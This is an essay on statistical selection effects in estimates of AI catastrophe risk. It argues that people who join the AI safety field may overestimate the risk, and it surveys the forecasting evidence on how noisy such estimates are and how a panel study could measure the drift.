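Only part of this overestimate is about the risk. The value of working on AI safety depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much one more person can do to prevent it. If errors about the two contribute equally on a logarithmic scale, the risk accounts for half of the original 1.16, or 0.58. The rest comes from overestimating how much one more person can do, and a survey of only the probability of catastrophe would not detect people correcting that error.

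Causes with less reliable estimates have an unfair advantage in such comparisons. Titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones whose errors were four times as large. The true effects of both types came from the same distribution. The charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. With shrinkage, the chosen charity was well-studied about 90% of the time, and the choice between the two types was right about three quarters of the time. If estimates of AI risk are noisier than estimates of what a malaria programme achieves, error will draw more people towards AI than towards malaria. But the simulation assumes that the two types of cause are equally good on average, which people who choose AI safety dispute. If speculative causes vary more in their true value, their estimates need less shrinkage.

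### A threshold instead of a maximum

Unlike an auction, which has one winner, the AI safety field can take anyone whose estimate is high enough. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names the overestimate that results when people choose an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, and calls this curse the most general of the three.

If people join the field when their estimates pass a threshold, the size of the effect depends on the share of people who pass it, not on the size of the population. In the example population centred on 5%, the highest estimate would be about 57% among 1,000 people and about 71% among 10,000, but the top tenth would average 23% in both cases. If the field grows by attracting a larger share of the population, its new members' estimates will start closer to the population average.

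Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a manager whose current policy earns 100 and who can replace it with a new one. The average new policy would earn 90, and true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should demand an estimate of at least 110, because an estimate of 110 shrinks halfway toward the average of 90, to 100. A new policy estimated to earn 105 looks better than the current one but would, on average, earn less.

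The same reasoning applies to someone who would join the AI safety field if their fully informed estimate were at least 10%. With a population average of 5% and a noise share of one half, they should wait until their first estimate reaches 19%. If they join as soon as it reaches 10%, their estimate will fall to about 7% on average as they learn more, which is below the 10% they require for joining.

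### No payoff to reveal the error

Rasmusen assumes that a policy's true value becomes known once the manager adopts it. Oil companies similarly learn whether a tract contains oil by drilling it. Following Harrison and March (1984), Smith and Winkler use the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the result of a choice and what the decision maker expected, which is a disappointment when negative. Smith and Winkler acknowledge that the true value of a choice under uncertainty usually stays hidden, since a good investment can fail through bad luck. Over many decisions, however, luck averages out and the disappointment becomes visible, as it did over the 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

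People who join the AI safety field get no comparable outcome to check their estimates against. The catastrophe may be decades away, and the forecast concerns a single event. If the world reached 2100 safely, that would favour an estimate of 5% over one of 25% by only 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.27 to 1. This would shift the log-odds between the two estimates by 0.24, much less than the 1.85 gap in log-odds between the summit attendees and the AI authors. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but might leave no survivors to compare the two.

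An entrant can therefore be disappointed in Harrison and March's sense only by revising a belief. That requires evidence about the risk itself, such as a rebuttal of an argument that once seemed convincing or an experiment in which a feared behaviour fails to appear. The word "disappointment" also fits less well here. An oil company that drills a dry well has lost money, but an entrant who learns that catastrophe is less likely gets good news about the world, along with a weaker reason for having changed careers.

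## When entrants' estimates should not fall

An objection to the whole prediction is that people can shrink their estimates before they join the AI safety field, so only careless entrants should expect their estimates to fall, however strongly entry depends on those estimates.

### The martingale property

The objection rests on the martingale property, the rule that a Bayesian's expected future estimate equals the present one. If p is the probability someone assigns now and p′ is the probability they will assign after seeing some evidence, then

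E[p′] = p

An entrant's current probability of catastrophe is an average of the probabilities that future evidence could lead them to, weighted by how likely each one is. An entrant who expects their estimate to fall on average has a reason to lower it now, to the point where they no longer expect a fall.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, explains that the rule constrains the average change in an estimate but still allows one direction to be more likely than the other. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next AI model will be frighteningly capable. They put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. When the model comes out, they have an 80% chance of raising their estimate by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the average change is zero.

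An entrant can predict that their estimate will probably fall without making a mistake. Someone at 25% can be 80% confident of ending up at 11%, provided they see a 20% chance of ending up at 81%. If the evidence differed from person to person, the median of a group of such entrants would fall to 11% while their average stayed at 25%. So a falling median doesn't show that anyone broke the rule that a current estimate should equal the expected future estimate. Average log-odds can also fall without any mistake. If new evidence is equally likely to take an entrant from 23% to 36% or to 10%, the expected percentage stays the same but the expected log-odds fall by 0.18. A researcher who wants to know whether entrants reason like Bayesians should therefore look at average percentages as well.

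The order in which evidence arrives matters too. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, which makes their risk of death 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will learn this from a sign a mile downstream. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, people who think that advanced AI will probably arrive soon, and that it carries a small risk, should expect to become more worried as it approaches, and less worried later if the danger proves small.

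As a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out, however, someone who thinks the risk is the same every year until a fixed date must lower their estimate after each safe year. A 25% estimate for the period from 2026 to 2100 would fall to 23.5% after five safe years.

The rule also limits how likely people should think a large increase in their own estimate is. The chance of an x-fold increase should be at most 1 in x, so an entrant at 10% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%. Carlsmith admits he broke this limit. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. This implied a risk of about 8% if such AI was built, but he soon realised that actually facing such AI would frighten him more than an 8% risk should. He more than doubled his estimate, and suspects that the original number was wrong.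 His case shows that a thoughtful person who works on AI risk can violate the martingale property, and that the correction can be upward.

### Selection and the Bayesian discount

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that selection need not upset this kind of reasoning. A Bayesian's conclusion already takes account of all the data, so it shouldn't depend on whether the data also led someone to ask the question. This argument would apply to entrants even though they are selected for unusually high estimates.

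Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008) illustrates this with a laboratory that tests ten drugs and picks the one with the best result. The true effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measurement errors have a variance of 4. By Bayes' rule, the laboratory should divide any measured effect by five, so a drug that measured 3 has an expected true effect of 0.6. This estimate is the same whether the laboratory picked the drug in advance or because it scored highest. In Senn's simulation, true effects rose by 0.19 per unit of measured effect among 500 drugs picked at random and by 0.20 among 500 that had each scored highest of ten, a difference due to chance. The highest-scoring drugs do have inflated measurements, but dividing by five already removes more from a high measurement than from a low one.

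*Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the difference between estimating the winner's true effect from its measurement alone and estimating it from the measurement plus the fact that it was the highest. In Senn's example that difference is zero. Likewise, if entrants have already discounted their estimates for error and decide whether to join based on the discounted estimates, they learn nothing more about their error from having joined.

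As with any shrinkage, this works only if the prior is right. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 quantities and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. With the correct prior, the 95% credible intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, even among the 932. With a flat prior, which applies no discount, they contained it 95% of the time across all 100,000 but only 65% of the time among the 932. By the same reasoning, AI researchers as a whole could have well-calibrated estimates while those who join the safety field do not.

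Dawid warned that selection makes the choice of prior matter much more. In a comment published with Senn (2013) in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, he wrote that a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* adds to the evidence from auctions that most people don't discount enough. In its four studies, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, apparently because they didn't allow for selection. If entrants are similar, the objection reduces the expected fall but doesn't eliminate it.

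### One truth for everyone

Senn's ten drugs each have their own true effect, whereas people who estimate AI risk are all estimating the same thing. If they share a prior and a definition of catastrophe, they would all reach the same estimate once fully informed. If that estimate is high, many of their current estimates would be too low at the same time.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using tests of changes to an online product. If a company tests many different changes and launches those that do well, a Bayesian with a good prior can estimate the launched changes' effects without correcting for selection. But if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, the Bayesian must correct for the discarded ones.

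Suppose that everyone has the same prior for the fully informed estimate, a normal distribution in log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scale is set so that 0 corresponds to 5%, 1 to about 13% and 2 to 28%. Each person receives a signal equal to the fully informed estimate plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and joins the field if the signal exceeds 1. Since the prior and the signal are equally reliable, everyone correctly halves their signal to get their estimate.

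| Truth | Share who join | Entrants' first estimate | Population's first estimate | Entrants' drift | Relative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.69 | −0.50 | −1.69 | −1.19 |
| 0 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.14 | 1.00 | +0.86 | −0.14 |

The last two columns show what happens if everyone learns the truth, with relative drift measured against the whole population. If the truth is 1, half the population joins. The entrants' signals average 1.80, so their estimates average 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the population. When everyone learns the truth, the entrants' average estimate rises by 0.10 and the population's by 0.50, which eliminates the entrants' lead of 0.40. If the truth is 2, entrants were too optimistic even though they were more worried than everyone else.

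The martingale property still holds. Entrants' average estimate starts and ends at 0.92 across all possible true values, weighted by how likely each value is and how many people join if it is the true one. A true value of 2 is only about a seventh as likely as a true value of 0, but more than five times as many people join if it is 2. The rise in their estimates offsets most of the fall in entrants' estimates if the true value is 0.

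A survey, however, is taken in only one of these worlds. If we weight each possible truth by its prior probability, without extra weight for worlds where many people join, the expected drift in the entrants' average estimate is −0.79. Their average rises only if the truth is above 0.88, so it has an 81% chance of falling. Someone who shares the prior but has received no signal should therefore expect the average to fall, although each entrant correctly expects no change in their own estimate. The entrants have extra evidence, since their high signals suggest that the truth is high and that many others have joined.

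In *Bayesian Selective Inference*, Rasines and Young (2020) found a similar contrast in a simulation that kept only measurements above zero. The Bayesian intervals were well calibrated on average over the prior, but very poorly calibrated when the true value was low.

An outsider who hears only from entrants needs a correction that the entrants do not. Rasines and Young compare two questions that someone at a university might ask about students admitted for their high exam grades. To estimate each student's own ability, they can use the ordinary Bayesian discount. To estimate the average ability of everyone who took the exam, they must allow for the missing low grades. The two calculations are

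each student's own ability: posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

one shared value: posterior ∝ prior × likelihood ÷ probability of selection

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the probability of selection depends on the value being estimated. The division gives more weight to low values, under which few people would have passed the cut-off.

Suppose an outsider knows that the cut-off is 1 but not how many people joined, and learns that one randomly chosen entrant's signal was 2. The entrant's own estimate is 1.00, but the outsider's should be about 0.34, because the outsider could only have heard a signal above the cut-off. In Yekutieli's example, which has a cut-off of 0, the same kind of correction reduces an estimate from 0.5 to 0.1. Statisticians haven't settled when to use it. Rasines and Young recommend it generally, because it is often unclear which of the two situations applies. Harville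 (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also considers an alternative to the conventional view that a Bayesian needs no adjustment.

### Why relative drift is the sounder test

In the example, entrants' estimates can rise or fall, but relative drift is negative whatever the truth is. Comparing entrants with people who stayed out is easier to arrange than comparing them with the whole population, and the result varies even less with the truth. Entrants start 0.91 above people who stayed out if the truth is 0 or 2, and 0.80 above them if it is 1.

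Entrants' lead can shrink even if people learn only part of the truth. If everyone receives a second signal as reliable as the first, the first signal's weight in their estimates drops from a half to a third. Entrants then lose a third of their lead, whatever the truth is.

However, both groups have to learn. Suppose the truth is 1 and only the entrants find out. They rise from 0.90 to 1 while those who stayed out remain at 0.10, so the gap grows from 0.80 to 0.90. An observer might conclude that worried colleagues had pushed the entrants' estimates up, when the entrants had only corrected their errors. Entrants converge on the population's original average only if that average was right, which would be true here only if the truth were 0.

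A population of good Bayesians can be wrong on average. Each person's estimate is right on average given their evidence, but the estimates need not be right on average given the truth. If the truth is 1, the signals average 1 and everyone halves them, so the estimates average 0.5. Senn (2008) compares confusing these two kinds of average to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European.

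### Differing priors

The argument so far assumes that everyone has the same prior. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that rational people with different priors tend to be too optimistic about their own choices, through a mechanism like the optimizer's curse. Each person sees no reason to change their own estimate, but others can see a reason to expect disappointment.

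The same disagreement can arise over AI risk. Suppose an entrant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and an outsider puts it at 5%, and both are waiting for the result of an experiment. They agree that the result has a 60% chance of being alarming if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't.

| | Entrant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 5% |
| Probability of an alarming result | 30% | 22% |
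| Estimate after an alarming result | 50% | 14% |
| Estimate after a reassuring result | 14% | 3% |
| Own expected estimate afterwards | 25% | 5% |

Neither the entrant nor the outsider expects their own estimate to change on average. But the outsider thinks a reassuring result is more likely than the entrant does, and so expects the entrant's estimate to fall from 25% to 22%. The entrant expects the outsider's estimate to rise slightly. Both can know this and still disagree about who is right.

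An alarming result from the experiment triples both the entrant's and the outsider's odds of catastrophe, and a reassuring one halves them. Their log-odds differ by 1.85 before the experiment and by the same amount after either result. Shared evidence short of certainty will not change this gap, as long as they agree on how strongly each piece of evidence favours catastrophe. Differing priors can therefore make the outsider expect the entrant's percentage to fall, even though the gap in log-odds stays the same.

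Learning can also be less effective when people disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) describes people who overestimate the precision of some sources and so give them too much weight. As they get more data, their overconfidence in their conclusions tends to grow. An entrant who overrates a group of alarming authors might read a hundred more of their essays and become more certain, while lowering their own estimate little or not at all.

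It can be hard to tell a differing prior from an error. Someone may start with a high prior because of a conviction about how technologies develop, or because of a film they saw as a teenager. The prior counts as estimation noise if they would give it up after learning where it came from, and as a persistent difference if they would keep it after considering everything.

### Whether entrants should lower their estimates now

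Entrants who accept the argument about selection should lower their estimates immediately if they adopted the probability that the arguments for catastrophe seemed to imply, without asking how often equally convincing arguments turn out to be wrong. If they have already discounted for this, they should not do so again. For example, someone who has correctly halved a signal of 2 to 1 should not halve it again on reading that worried people are more likely to join the field.

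Entrants also need to consider how the evidence reached them. Senn's 2013 article describes an experimenter who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, divides them at random into ten batches of 20 and reports only the batch with the highest average. Even a Bayesian must correct for this selection. An entrant's friends may have shared only the most frightening of many essays about the same risk. In that case, the entrant should lower their estimate even if they correctly weighed every essay they read.

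Other people's estimates are also evidence, especially when everyone is estimating the same thing. Senn's 2008 article extends the drug example to compounds that may resemble one another. In one setting, where the measurement errors have a variance of one half, a compound measured at 3 has an expected true effect of 2 if its effect is unrelated to the others'. If it is instead one of 100 compounds with identical true effects, and the other 99 averaged 1, the estimate drops to about 1. The estimate drops because of the other measurements, and knowing that the compound scored highest doesn't change it further.

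Applying this to AI risk won't always lower an entrant's estimate. If the truth is 1 in the signal example, the average entrant's estimate is 0.90 and the population's is 0.50. An entrant who learns the population's average, and knows that everyone has halved an independent signal, can double that average to get the true value. They should then raise their estimate to 1 rather than lower it towards 0.50. In practice, people read many of the same sources, so their errors are not independent, and nobody knows how much AI authors had already discounted when they gave a median of 5%. If they hadn't discounted at all, there would be no reason to double that figure.

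Other entrants' estimates are less informative. As the truth rises from 0 to 2, the population's average rises by 1.00, but the entrants' average rises by only 0.38, from 0.76 to 1.14, because the cut-off keeps it high even when the truth is low. A newcomer who finds that most colleagues share their worry has therefore learned less than it may seem, particularly if those colleagues read the same essays before joining.

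A track record would correct estimates more directly. The economists Antler and Bachi describe reference class forecasting, in which a company whose past estimates averaged 10% too high discounts its next one by 10%. Nobody can compile such a record for AI catastrophe, which would be a single event, so entrants have to judge how much of the disagreement between people is noise and set the discount accordingly.

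## How much of an AI risk estimate is noise

The predicted drift is proportional to the noise share, but nobody seems to have measured that share for AI risk. Surveys and forecasting research offer some clues, but to use them we have to separate errors in what people believe from errors they make only when filling in a form.

### Answer noise

Someone who thinks the risk is "maybe 10 or 20%" might write 10% on Monday and 20% on Tuesday without having changed their mind. This answer noise adds a term to the earlier decomposition:

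survey answer = population average + persistent difference + estimation noise + answer noise

| | Example | Still there in a survey the next day | Still there after full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent difference | A broader definition of catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
| Estimation noise | Belief in a misleading essay | Yes | No |
| Answer noise | Hesitation between 10% and 20% | No | No |

Only errors that influenced the decision to join make average estimates drift after people join. For example, someone who misreads a graph, changes careers in alarm, and later corrects the error contributes to the drift. People who join for unrelated reasons, such as a friend's job offer, also correct their errors, but upward and downward errors are equally common among them, so the corrections cancel out. Random noise in answers to a survey taken after people join can't have influenced their decision,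 so it makes the answers more spread out without changing their average log-odds.

Answer noise matters if analysts select people by their answers. In the example population centred on 5%, suppose beliefs have a variance of 1 in log-odds and answer noise adds 0.25. If a researcher picks the tenth of people with the highest answers, those answers will average 27%. If the same people answer again the next day, they will average 20%, even though their beliefs have not changed. Picking the tenth with the highest beliefs would give an average of 23% on both days. A fellowship that admitted applicants based on the probability they wrote on the form would create the same problem.

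Noise in answers also makes people seem to disagree more than they do, so analysts should remove it from the variance before calculating a noise share.

### Wording and format

The most striking evidence that answers are unstable comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The 2022 medians from Karger and colleagues come from this tournament.

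The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of its reports on the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

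The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. In log-odds, the drop was 13.3, seven times the gap between the summit attendees and the AI authors. The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it doesn't show which change had more effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested testing this by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others a list of more common events as odds. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

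Even surveys that ask for percentages can disagree. A US survey by Rethink Priorities (2024) found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Most of the public probably has no settled number in mind, so their answers depend heavily on the question.

Format matters less for some other forecasts. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* asked people to predict the results of three studies in development economics. It randomly varied the units, the reference values and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts. But the questions were not about very unlikely events, where a percentage scale leaves little room between 1% and zero.

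AI researchers' answers about extinction also seem fairly stable. Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% when they asked about AI advances in general, and 10% when they asked only about catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI. Answers to the narrower question should have been no higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. But the share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% on the general question to 51% on the narrower one. Because people favour round numbers, this shift of four percentage points was enough to double the median. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, a shift of that size could be due to chance.

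Grace and colleagues found a larger effect for the date when machines will be able to outperform humans at every task. People who were given years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of this 34 years away, while people who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. If someone's risk estimate depends on when such AI will arrive, it could therefore change with how they first thought about timing.

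An answer format, such as percentages, creates noise in estimates only if it influences some people's beliefs more than others'. A person who has always thought about AI risk in percentages may treat 1% as the lowest reasonable answer, and decide to change careers partly because a 1% risk of human extinction seems unacceptably high.

### Disagreement between people

Participants in the tournament disagreed widely about AI. Grilo (2024) analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Seven of the forecasts were exactly zero. The rest, converted from his annual figures, had a median of about 1%, a 5th percentile of about one in a million and a 95th percentile of 37%. In the annual figures, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear war.

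The wider spread for AI could mean that people make larger errors when they have less evidence, or that their priors matter more. Much of the spread comes from very low estimates. In log-odds, the 5th percentile is 9.3 below the median, while the 95th is only 4.1 above it. The difference between one in a million and one in ten thousand may be mostly noise, but neither estimate is likely to lead someone to join the field. Predicting drift therefore depends on how much noise there is in the upper half of the distribution, where most entrants come from.

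Several findings suggest that much of the disagreement is persistent. The institute reports that estimates were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to do the same for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A misleading essay about AI shouldn't make someone more worried about nuclear war, but a cautious temperament or a general belief that civilisation is fragile would raise both estimates, and would probably survive a year of reading about AI. One reader of the announcement suggested giving participants a personality test, theorising that neuroticism reflects a strong prior that the world is dangerous.

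This pattern is much weaker in forecasts on ordinary topics. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) compared people's forecasts on pairs of unrelated geopolitical events and found an average correlation of only 0.12. Someone who gave an unusually high probability for one event was therefore only slightly more likely to do so for another. This suggests that the correlation between people's estimates of different existential risks probably reflects more than a general habit of giving high or low numbers.

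But it could still reflect error. For example, someone who treats 1% as the lowest reasonable answer will overestimate every remote risk until they learn to use smaller numbers. Group membership could also contribute. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that has long worried about several of these risks. The experts also gave higher estimates of extinction risk overall.

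The participants most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If their disagreement about extinction came from different beliefs about current AI systems, they should have disagreed about the next few years as well. They could still have been wrong about the more distant future, but news about AI progress would be slow to correct those errors.

Definitions can also create large, persistent differences. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Two people with identical beliefs could differ by 1.48 in log-odds because they take "catastrophe" to mean different events.

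Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If people who misjudge their colleagues' views also tend to misjudge the evidence, high estimates may contain more upward error. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and nobody yet knows whether people who are good at predicting colleagues' views are also good at predicting events a century away.

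### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a survey after a few days can measure answer noise. If people haven't learned anything in between, any change in their answers is answer noise. Its variance is half the variance of the differences between first and second answers:

answer noise variance = Var(first answer − second answer) / 2

Equivalently, if the two sets of answers are equally spread out, the share of variance due to answer noise is one minus the correlation between them. In the example where the top tenth fell from 27% to 20% overnight, the correlation would be 0.8, so a fifth of the variance is answer noise. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

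Repeating the survey within a few days can't separate estimation noise from persistent differences, because neither changes that quickly. Separating them requires a third survey, after people have had time to learn.

Older experiments suggest that people can give fairly consistent probabilities. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993) had people express probabilities as numbers, pie diagrams and odds, and found their answers reliable in all three formats. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales and found them equally reliable, so a number like 23% is no more repeatable than a rating, even though it looks more precise.

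The 1993 study also found that people's probabilities fell slightly over time. If the same happens with AI risk, entrants' estimates could fall a little merely because they have answered the question before. Detecting this would require a comparison group that answers the question as many times as the entrants do.

Nobody seems to have published a short-term retest of AI risk estimates. Recent forecasting research has concentrated on questions whose answers can be checked. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025), for example, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. Skill on such questions may not carry over to AI catastrophe. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that good general calibration doesn't translate well to rare events, and that tournaments could not yet assess accuracy on improbable long-run questions. It has language models forecast a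 simulated world that researchers can replay many times, so even an unlikely event has a measurable probability. Researchers could use the same method to measure how noisy people's estimates of small probabilities are.

### The bias-information-noise model

For questions with known outcomes, Satopää and colleagues divide forecasting error into lack of information, noise and bias. In their example, a fair coin is tossed twice and a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%. If the forecaster learns the first result, they should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Their forecasts then vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. If they instead mistake an unrelated toss for the first one, their forecasts vary just as much but have no connection with the outcome, so the variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly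 thinks the coin favours heads has a bias.

For real events, the model assumes that all the relevant signals add up to a hidden total, Z\*, and that the event happens if this total is positive. Each forecaster has their own version of the total, Z. With the variance of Z\* set to 1,

bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The figures below come from forecasts made 30 days before the outcome of each of 140 questions.

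| Group | Information | Noise | Noise as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.32 | 1.02 | 76% |
| Trained teams | 0.44 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Superforecasters | 0.60 | 0.28 | 32% |

Even among superforecasters, noise made up about a third of the variance. Some of this noise must have been answer noise. In another comparison, a short tutorial on probability reduced individuals' noise from 0.91 to 0.70 without increasing their information. Satopää and colleagues suspect the tutorial helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers.

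The percentages in the table describe how forecasts vary across many events, so they can't be read as the share of noise in AI risk estimates, which describes how people differ on one event. The model also counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, which would include a forecaster's lasting pessimism. It can't be applied directly to AI catastrophe because it needs the outcomes of many similar events. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same model to language models that answered each question five times, but the calculation still needed outcomes.

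The model assumes that forecasters don't know how noisy they are. If they had already shrunk their forecasts correctly, the results would look the same as those of noiseless forecasters with less information, and more data would not distinguish the two.

### A plausible range

The correlation between people's answers about different risks and the correlation between their repeated answers about the same risk could together give an upper limit on the noise share. Suppose that, in log-odds, answers about AI and nuclear war have a correlation of 0.5, and repeated answers about AI have a correlation of 0.8. Then 50% of the variance in answers about AI is common to both risks, 20% is answer noise, and the remaining 30% is specific to AI and stable from day to day. If the common part is entirely persistent, estimation noise can make up at most 30/80, or 38%, of the variance that reflects real beliefs.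 If the correlation between risks were only 0.3, the limit would be 63%.

These correlations are invented, since the institute's announcement gives no coefficient and there is no retest. The upper limit would also be too low if learning removed some of the common part, for example when people learn to use probabilities below 1%. The same data would not set a lower limit, because differing priors and definitions could account for everything specific to AI.

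A noise share between about 10% and 60% seems reasonable, though this range is a judgement, not a measurement. A higher share is hard to reconcile with the correlation between risks and the agreement about shorter-run indicators. A lower share seems unlikely because people would have to make very few independent errors about an unprecedented event, and even superforecasters' predictions about next month's news contain substantial noise. The example entrants, who start at 23%, would fall to 20% after full learning if the noise share is 10%, and to 10% if it is 60%.

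## How to test for the drift

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would give better evidence about the noise in AI risk estimates. Researchers would ask applicants to AI safety jobs and fellowships how likely a catastrophe is, ask again after some of them had joined the field, and compare how estimates changed among those who joined and those who didn't. AI safety programmes don't seem to publish such data. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports an audit of 17 programmes, none of which publishes a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants.

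### A precedent from economics students

Economists have studied a similar problem in their own students, who behave more selfishly than other students in some experiments. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, or economics courses may make people more selfish.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Economics majors defected 60% of the time and other students 39%. To look for an effect of training, the researchers compared younger and older students in the versions of the game that didn't allow promises. Among students outside economics, the defection rate was 54% for those in their first two years and 40% for those in later years. Among economics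 majors, the rates were 74% and 70%. Economics courses may have limited a general trend towards cooperation, but the younger and older students were different people and may have differed in other ways.

Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students at the start and end of a semester. They asked, for example, how likely the students would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. The share of students whose answers became less honest was largest in a microeconomics class whose instructor stressed the prisoner's dilemma, smaller in a second microeconomics class, and smallest in an astronomy class. Without the astronomy class, a reader could have attributed the change to a semester at university. Frank and colleagues considered their evidence about the effect of training much weaker than their evidence that economists behave differently.

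*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) has better data, from the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The data cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund 62% of the time, compared with 69% for other students. New students make their first decision before attending a lecture, and economics students already gave less often at that point (68% compared with 73%).

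A comparison of students at different stages seemed to show an effect of training as well. When economics students moved to the main stage of their degree, after about two years, their probability of giving was 6.9 percentage points lower than expected from the pattern in other subjects. But many students fail the exam between the two stages, so the main stage contains a different mix of people. The effect disappeared when Frey and Meier compared each student only with their own earlier decisions. In that analysis, students in other subjects became more likely to give after their first decision and economics students did not, a difference that a study starting a semester later would have missed.

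Later studies found different effects of economics training. *Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used donation records from the University of Washington and found that economics majors gave less only because less generous students chose the major, while economics courses reduced giving among students majoring in other subjects. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) studied 207 students in four microeconomics courses and a nutrition course, who played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. The economics students started out slightly less generous, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) followed more than 900 business and economics students and found that they became less prosocial than a comparable control group. The studies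 measured different things over different periods, which may explain some of the difference in results.

If economics students are less generous than their peers only because less generous people choose economics, the gap should remain stable, since their lower generosity isn't an error that better information would correct. People who enter AI safety may have overestimated the risk of catastrophe, so their estimates could fall as they correct that error and rise under the influence of colleagues. A study has to detect both effects, even if they happen at the same time.

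### When and how to ask

The first survey should reach people before they join. In the earlier example of entrants who read for 10 hours a week, average log-odds fall by 0.81 between the decision to join and the end of the first year. A researcher who first surveyed them after four weeks would see only 0.38 of that fall, and one who started after twelve weeks would see 0.16.

Even a survey of applicants can come too late to capture their initial estimates. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists 218 alumni of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, and 33 of them had already completed another fellowship. Researchers should analyse such people separately, since much of the error in their early estimates may be gone. Applicants may also have spent months reading since they decided to change careers. A study could avoid both problems by surveying a broad group, such as new AI graduate students,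 and waiting to see who joins the field. This would be expensive. If one student in twenty joined, the researchers would have to survey more than 2,300 to get 117 entrants.

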